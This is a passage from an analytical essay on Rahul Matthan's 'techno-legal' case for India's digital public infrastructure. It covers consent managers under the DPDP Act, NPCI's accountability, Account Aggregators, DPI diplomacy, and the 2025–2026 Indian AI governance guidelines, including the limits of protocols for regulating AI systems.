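The law has to govern the copy of the data that a recipient keeps, and it is taking effect in stages. Under the DPDP Act, a consent manager is accountable to the people whose consent it manages and must register with a new Data Protection Board. The government's rules of November 2025 require a consent manager to be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, to keep records of consent for seven years, and to be unable to read the data it passes on. The provisions on the Board took effect at once. The rules scheduled the registration of consent managers for November 2026 and most of the duties on companies, including erasing data when someone withdraws consent, for May 2027. On that timetable, registration opens before the statutory right to use a consent manager begins. Account Aggregators already operate under separate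 RBI rules.

India's finance ministry reported in September 2025 that about 112 million people had linked accounts to an aggregator, four years after the system's launch. That is far fewer than use UPI, and the figure does not measure how many of those people went on to share data or get a loan.

### What the borrower understands

Matthan himself raises a good objection to building data protection on consent. He told Rajagopalan that informed consent requires a company to tell people everything relevant, which nobody could absorb for even one service, let alone the hundreds they use. His example is the Facebook feature that let apps see data about users' friends. People liked it because it helped them find lost acquaintances, but they did not realise that it also gave researchers a huge pool of people to analyse, which led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

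Through an Account Aggregator, the seller sees one request for one purpose with an end date, which is much better than a forty-page privacy policy. But she cannot know what the lender will infer from the records. Six months of payments can reveal an illness, a religion or a failing marriage, and a request can be accurately labelled "loan assessment" without mentioning any of this. She also needs the money, so if refusing means no loan, a clearer form does not give her much more choice.

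DEPA records and enforces a borrower's decision very well, but it can't make that decision informed. A regulator could help by limiting what data a lender may request for each kind of loan, so that the borrower has less to judge. The machine-readable format would make such limits easy to check. This would be closer to Matthan's own theory than relying on the borrower's consent, since the protection would not depend on what she understood. He doesn't offer anything like this in the interview, and says of the whole problem, "I don't know if there are clear solutions".

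### "Alt Big Tech"

If protocols are to do what laws do, it matters who writes them. According to its own list of responsibilities, NPCI sets UPI's rules, approves the banks and apps that join, and can audit them. In *India's Policy Responses to Big Tech* (2022), the lawyer Smriti Parsheera studied UPI, DEPA and a similar network for online shopping, and warned that such systems could become dominant themselves, as "alt big tech".

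She made the argument again in a 2024 essay for CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania. A body like NPCI has a state-backed monopoly. It gathers data from the whole network, decides who may enter, and controls the technical standards that everyone else must follow. The RBI began the process of licensing a competitor in 2019, but five years later it had licensed nobody, saying that none of the applications was innovative enough.

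NPCI has much of the power of a public body, but its ownership makes it hard to hold to account. State-owned banks hold most of its shares, according to *Digital Sovereignty and Payments* (2024), but the government itself owns none. The India Forum's *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* reports that during debate on the payments bill of 2006, the finance minister promised that nobody would own more than 10%. Parsheera notes that citizens can't use India's freedom of information law to find out what NPCI is doing.

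Matthan replied in a column called *Alt Big Tech*. He accepts that NPCI and similar bodies need firm rules on privacy and security, but he thinks Parsheera gives too much weight to private ownership, because the RBI supervises NPCI and has a seat on its board, and the owners are too varied for any one of them to turn the system to its own profit. He also sees these bodies as a new kind of regulatory institution, needed to keep the central registers, certify each newcomer's software and test new products before launch. Ordinary regulators lack the engineers for this work, and he does not think they can simply outsource it to private firms.

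The last point is persuasive, but the point about ownership is weaker. Parsheera says in the CASI essay that she objects to the missing safeguards, not to private ownership itself. Varied ownership may prevent one bank from taking over, but it doesn't prevent established firms from jointly keeping others out, which is what worries Rajagopalan. Matthan told her that the board is "quite a rigorous and independent" one, based on two or three meetings he had attended, and that Google Pay and PhonePe are both represented on it. If so, the companies over the 30% cap have a say in the body that keeps postponing the cap.

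Matthan has a better argument against a second NPCI. If the two networks could not exchange payments, they would be a nuisance for shops. If they could, they would need a shared layer to connect them, and whoever ran it would hold the real power. He calls this "turtles all the way down". But phone companies compete and still connect each other's calls, and Indian payments already have a shared bottom layer, because the banks settle through the RBI.

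### The August 2026 study

*Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India* (Trikanad, Katira, Kulshrestha and Grover, 2026) compares six Indian systems with the ideals their promoters claim for them. It draws mainly on laws, rules and official documents, and covers ownership, governance, whether people can refuse to use a system, economic incentives, data use, openness and security. Part of its scorecard appears below.

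| System | Who runs it | Public consultation | Who can connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTag (road tolls) | NPCI and a highways company, both part private | None on record | Certain banks |
| Aadhaar eKYC | UIDAI | None | Organisations UIDAI designates |
| DigiLocker (documents) | The IT ministry | Two, both after launch | Organisations that complete formal onboarding |
| Account Aggregator | Private firms with RBI licences | One in 2016, none since | Licensed participants |
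| Bharat Connect (bills) | A for-profit subsidiary of NPCI | Before launch | Firms NPCI certifies |
| UPI | NPCI | None | Firms with permission |

Matthan wants democratic values written into the code, so the findings on public consultation are the most damaging to his case. Trikanad and colleagues found that none of the six systems had an active forum where the public could take part. They also found that private companies perform key functions, sometimes including oversight, and that the core software is mostly closed. UPI's technical specifications used to be public, but no longer are.

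On openness, Rajagopalan objected that economists expect a public good to exclude nobody. Matthan replied that the term "digital public infrastructure" does not imply this. He is right about the definition, but the study also measures the systems against the Indian government's own claims and finds that they fall short of those too.

Trikanad and colleagues conclude that these systems are worse for privacy than comparable commercial services, because they tie people's activity to government identifiers and gather data where the state can reach it under broad exemptions. That seems right for Aadhaar, but it fits Account Aggregators less well, since they have no central store of data. For Account Aggregators, Trikanad and colleagues object to lenders reusing the data for credit profiling and steering borrowers into consenting during a loan application. Their study relies on documents, so it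 can show that the rules allow these practices but not how often they happen.

### Keeping the protocols up to date

Matthan himself worries that official protocols will become outdated. He told Rajagopalan that the RBI's technology arm, ReBIT, was not improving the core protocol as fast as it should, and that upgrading software is "not the core skill set of the government". He was happier with NPCI, which had announced payments by voice and on basic phones. Rajagopalan doubted that NPCI would keep innovating once its founding generation left, because a non-profit with no competitor has little reason to, and Matthan said he had no answer to that.

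Matthan proposes handing the protocols to independent, non-profit standards organisations like the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintain the standards behind the internet and the web. He wants their governance to prevent capture by companies or a government department, but leaves the details to others.

Those bodies depend on publishing their work so that outsiders can find faults and build their own versions. NPCI would have to become much more open before such a body could look after UPI. Matthan has urged NPCI to release its code, and reports that it told him running the country's payments is already more than a full-time job. Account Aggregators would be an easier place to start, because DEPA's protocols are already public and no company would have to give up control of a switch.

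## The idea in Indian diplomacy and AI policy

In September 2023, under India's presidency, leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed on a definition of DPI in their New Delhi declaration. *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) summarises the definition as digital systems that public and private bodies build on open standards to deliver services to a whole society. The leaders added that these systems should be accountable and respect privacy, personal data and intellectual property.

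The definition gave diplomats a name for Matthan's cause, but it leaves out much of his theory. A government could accept it in full and still let companies or conventional regulators set the rules.

It is hard to know how much of this Matthan influenced. He was advising the finance ministry at the time, and *What is the DPI Approach?*, his paper for negotiators, came out the same year. The book went on sale a month after the summit, too late to affect the declaration. Others had built the systems, and Matthan helped supply the vocabulary for presenting them abroad.

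Matthan kept making the case after the presidency ended. Matthan and Chaudhuri (2024), in *The Quad Should Support Democratic Public Infrastructure. This is Why*, addressed the United States, Japan, Australia and India two days before their leaders met in Delaware. They argued that small countries have to choose between expensive systems from global vendors and cheap ones from firms that undemocratic states sometimes subsidise, and that DPI would give these countries shared building blocks they could configure and control themselves. Matthan and Chaudhuri wrote that at least fifty countries were looking at such technology, and estimated that a pilot in a country of under 25 million people should cost no more than $2–3 million.

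This version of the argument no longer includes Europe. The book compares countries by who writes the rules. The article instead compares systems by who controls the infrastructure, and by that measure India and China look uncomfortably similar.

### Agreements and working systems

Rajkotwala and Jadhav report that by September 2026 India had signed agreements with at least 24 countries to cooperate on DPI. On 20 August a junior telecom minister offered open-source DPI frameworks to the ten other BRICS members, including China and Russia.

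Countries that sign an agreement to cooperate still have much to do before they have a working payment system. Matthan acknowledged the difficulty in *Taking Stock*, a January 2025 column on his site Ex Machina, writing that more than a year of deploying DPI around the world "has not been easy", despite all the endorsements and commitments. He still thought the achievements remarkable. The number of agreements mostly measures India's diplomacy. A better test would be how many people abroad use these systems every day, and whether the privacy rules in the code were kept when other countries adopted them.

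Rajkotwala and Jadhav object mainly that India itself has no statute that defines DPI or attaches safeguards to it. Aadhaar has its own Act, but UPI does not, and neither does Digi Yatra, an airport check-in system that uses facial recognition. UPI and Digi Yatra belong to non-profit companies that the state endorses. In 2025 Digi Yatra's chief executive said that the company wanted "DPI status" so that it could expand into hotels, offices and examinations, but did not explain who would grant that status.

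The government had maintained that Digi Yatra passengers' data was stored on their devices and shared only with the airports. In 2024 technical reporting alleged that the original app also sent data to Amazon cloud servers associated with the private firm that built it. The DPDP Act requires impact assessments and audits only from organisations that the government designates as significant. Nobody had to check independently that the app worked as described before millions of travellers used it.

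An Indian definition would not bind a foreign government, so it could not by itself protect anyone abroad. But the objection is a particular problem for Matthan, because in his scheme the legislature states the principles, and a country that imports only the software skips that step. India could at least write a model statute and offer it with the software.

### What a repressive government could change

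Matthan argues that a well-designed system would be hard for a repressive government to subvert, because so many services come to depend on the original design.

Suppose an authoritarian government adopts an identity system modelled on Aadhaar. Before the launch, its engineers add the search function that Aadhaar denies to outsiders, and a log of where each check takes place. No bank or ration shop depends on the original version yet, so the changes break nothing. Matthan's safeguard may restrain a government that inherits a mature system, but it does little against one installing a new one. Once banks and shops have connected, removing the search function becomes as hard as adding it would have been if the system had launched without it.

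Matthan and Chaudhuri's argument for DPI makes this problem worse. They recommend it partly because each country can customise it and keep sovereign control, but they cannot offer that freedom only to governments with good intentions. "Democratic public infrastructure" thus describes the governments they had in mind more than any property of the code. Two years later India offered its frameworks to China and Russia. Neither needs Indian software to watch its citizens, so the offer may change little there, but a smaller government with less technical capacity might gain a great deal from it.

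Open code has one advantage over a vendor's closed product. If a government publishes its version, outsiders can compare it with the original and see what has changed. India could offer technical help only to governments that publish their code and keep certain limits. Matthan and Chaudhuri wanted the Quad to discuss how to govern DPI, and expected Australia and Japan to insist on it. But they proposed choosing the recipient countries at the same time, rather than after settling the principles, which would have weakened any conditions.

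### "Techno-legal" AI policy

Matthan's influence is easier to document in AI policy. In January 2025 the IT ministry published a draft report on AI governance for comment. In a column on Ex Machina that month, he praised the report's light-touch supervision but warned that its reliance on regulatory principles from the Global North could stifle innovation. He wanted a framework closer to India's interests.

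The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, far more public consultation than most of India's DPI systems had. In July the ministry appointed a committee to review them and write the final version, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). An annexure lists Matthan as a member, which he confirms in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (2025). He adds that the committee unanimously took its seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", from an RBI report on AI in finance. He had also sat on the committee behind that report.

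Within a year, Matthan went from criticising the draft's principles to endorsing a final version based on principles he had helped write. Since the committee was unanimous, nobody can say how much of the change was his doing. Either way, the guidelines are not independent support for his book. Another member, Sharad Sharma, co-founded iSPIRT, the volunteer group that conceived DEPA, which the guidelines use as a leading example.

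The committee's definition of "techno-legal" is close to Matthan's. It means building legal requirements into a system through technical standards and protocols, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". But the committee relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary commitments by companies, and recommended techno-legal measures "to buttress" these. It saw no need yet for a separate AI law.

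Officials then broadened the term. On 23 January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser released a white paper on techno-legal governance, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. According to Independent Directors Databank's (2026) summary, the paper argues that traditional "command-and-control" laws are inadequate for AI systems that adapt and cross borders. Its definition, quoted in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, includes legal instruments and regulatory oversight as well as technical enforcement.

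That same week, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI needed a techno-legal approach, not just standalone laws. He wanted tools that detect deepfakes accurately enough to satisfy a court, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026). Such tools would help a judge deal with a breach after it happens, whereas Matthan's protocols are meant to prevent it. If "techno-legal" covers both, it covers nearly any regulation that involves software.

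### The summit and the turn towards a law

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. A document from PIB, the government's press bureau, presented the guidelines there as a "principle-based, techno-legal approach". The Pioneer's *Beyond the IT act*, a commentary from the time, described India's policy as a "Middle Path" between Europe's AI Act and a market-driven approach, which is almost exactly how the book places it. BehanBox's *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* (2026), which interviews two researchers from the non-profit IT for Change, complains that everyone at the summit talked of AI as a public good but that evidence, specifics and the communities themselves were missing.

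A month before the summit, Aneja (2026) criticised India's techno-legal approach in *Aligning AI with the Public Interest* as falling "noticeably short". She saw it as part of a wider retreat from regulation, in which American federal regulators had stepped back to protect their companies' lead over China and the EU was softening its commitments for fear of losing capital and falling behind. In her view, geopolitical anxiety and corporate influence had outweighed political will.

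Her account also weakens the idea of three distinct ways. If Europe is moving towards lighter regulation, India's approach differs less from Europe's. The 2025 guidelines already resembled the American way more than Matthan's, because a company can decline a voluntary commitment without losing any customers, a choice that a protocol was supposed to remove.

During 2026 the government moved towards conventional regulation. In February it required online platforms to remove deepfakes within three hours of an order from a court or competent authority. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that by April a new official body on AI governance was preparing to recommend a legal framework covering developers of large language models. In June Vaishnaw said that India needed a new AI law because the world had changed so much since the Information Technology Act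 of 2000. Nadkarni (2026) noted in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position. Also in June, the RBI gave banks until the 30th to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from frontier AI. In July the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, agreed that "probably the time has come" for separate legislation, as quoted in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

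Three-hour deadlines and board approvals belong to the second way. They may be sensible, but they suggest that Indian regulators had no protocol ready when they faced urgent AI risks.

The government still uses the term "techno-legal". On 8 October Vaishnaw promised that a consultation paper, to be released within a month, would be the foundation of a techno-legal framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He also stressed that industry must take responsibility for managing AI's problems, according to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026). By 6 December the paper was overdue, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

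India has not yet published a first proposal, but it has already run into the difficulty that Matthan saw in the EU's AI Act. His answer, in a March 2025 column on Ex Machina, is to regulate incrementally, keeping pace with the technology. A legislature could then pass broad principles now and leave the details for later, but regulators would still need to know which details software can enforce.

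### What a protocol can check in an AI system

A UPI message either follows the protocol or fails, but an AI model can answer the same question differently each time, and whether an answer is unfair or misleading often depends on facts outside the answer.

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to decide on the vegetable seller's loan. DEPA can check her consent, but not whether the model infers her religion from her payments and rates her lower because of it. Regulators could look for this bias by comparing the model's decisions on many similar borrowers, and the guidelines recommend algorithmic auditing. But an audit is a form of inspection, which Matthan hoped protocols would make unnecessary.

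The guidelines allow for this uncertainty. The committee called AI systems "inherently probabilistic" and recognised that they may cause harm despite reasonable precautions. It noted that the RBI's AI committee had asked financial regulators to be "tolerant" of first-time or one-off failures. Matthan thinks a protocol leaves no failures to excuse, but AI will produce many, and somebody will have to decide which ones to excuse.

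Control is just as difficult. NPCI can stop a payment app that breaks the rules from making payments by disconnecting it, but a chatbot that does not follow an Indian standard can still answer its users because it does not need a shared network to reach them. The government has some leverage over domestic developers because it could attach conditions to the help it gives them. By August 2025 it was offering more than 38,000 subsidised graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and supporting four start-ups that were building Indian models. But as Krishnan wrote in his foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a few global players hold most of the world's computing power, data and models, and they can do without India's subsidies.

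The committee's example, DEPA for AI Training, would apply rules to the data that goes into a model. Its privacy tools would make the use of personal data easier to audit, though they can also make the model perform worse. The committee conceded that DEPA has only "a limited role" once training is over. If a borrower withdraws consent after a developer has trained a model on her records, the withdrawal does not undo their effect on the model. That would require a technique for making models "unlearn" data, and such techniques are among the projects the government supports.

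The draft handbook for the scheme started an argument over whether individual consent can protect people in AI training at all. Shekhar replied for iSPIRT in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* that the design is modular and can evolve. That is a fair defence of an early draft, but it does not answer the critics, because a better module for recording consent would not show that consent protects people.

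DEPA seems to work best on much narrower questions. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes its first live use, in which a bank and a financial technology firm check whether one of the firm's customers already has an account at the bank. The customer's details arrive encrypted in a sealed computing environment, so the companies can get the answer without exposing those details to the bank. This protects privacy well, but the question has a definite answer that ordinary software could find.

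Labels for AI-generated content are a harder case. A developer can watermark every image its model produces, and a platform can check for the watermark automatically. But the committee acknowledged that malicious users can get around such safeguards, and a missing watermark does not show that an image is real. The committee also suggested certifying genuine material. That might help a newspaper prove where its photograph came from, but a villager's photograph of a collapsed bridge could be genuine without being certified.

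The argument applies best to actions an AI system takes through existing infrastructure. An AI assistant that pays through UPI still has to send a valid message, and the bank still runs its usual checks. If the assistant mishears two hundred rupees as two thousand, the payment could pass all of those checks. NPCI could reduce the damage by setting a lower limit for payments that software starts, without access to the model. The committee recommended something similar for automated trading, where circuit breakers can act faster than a human supervisor. But a payment limit would not help a farmer who gets dangerous pesticide advice from a chatbot, because the advice does not pass through a bank or any other shared system that could stop it.
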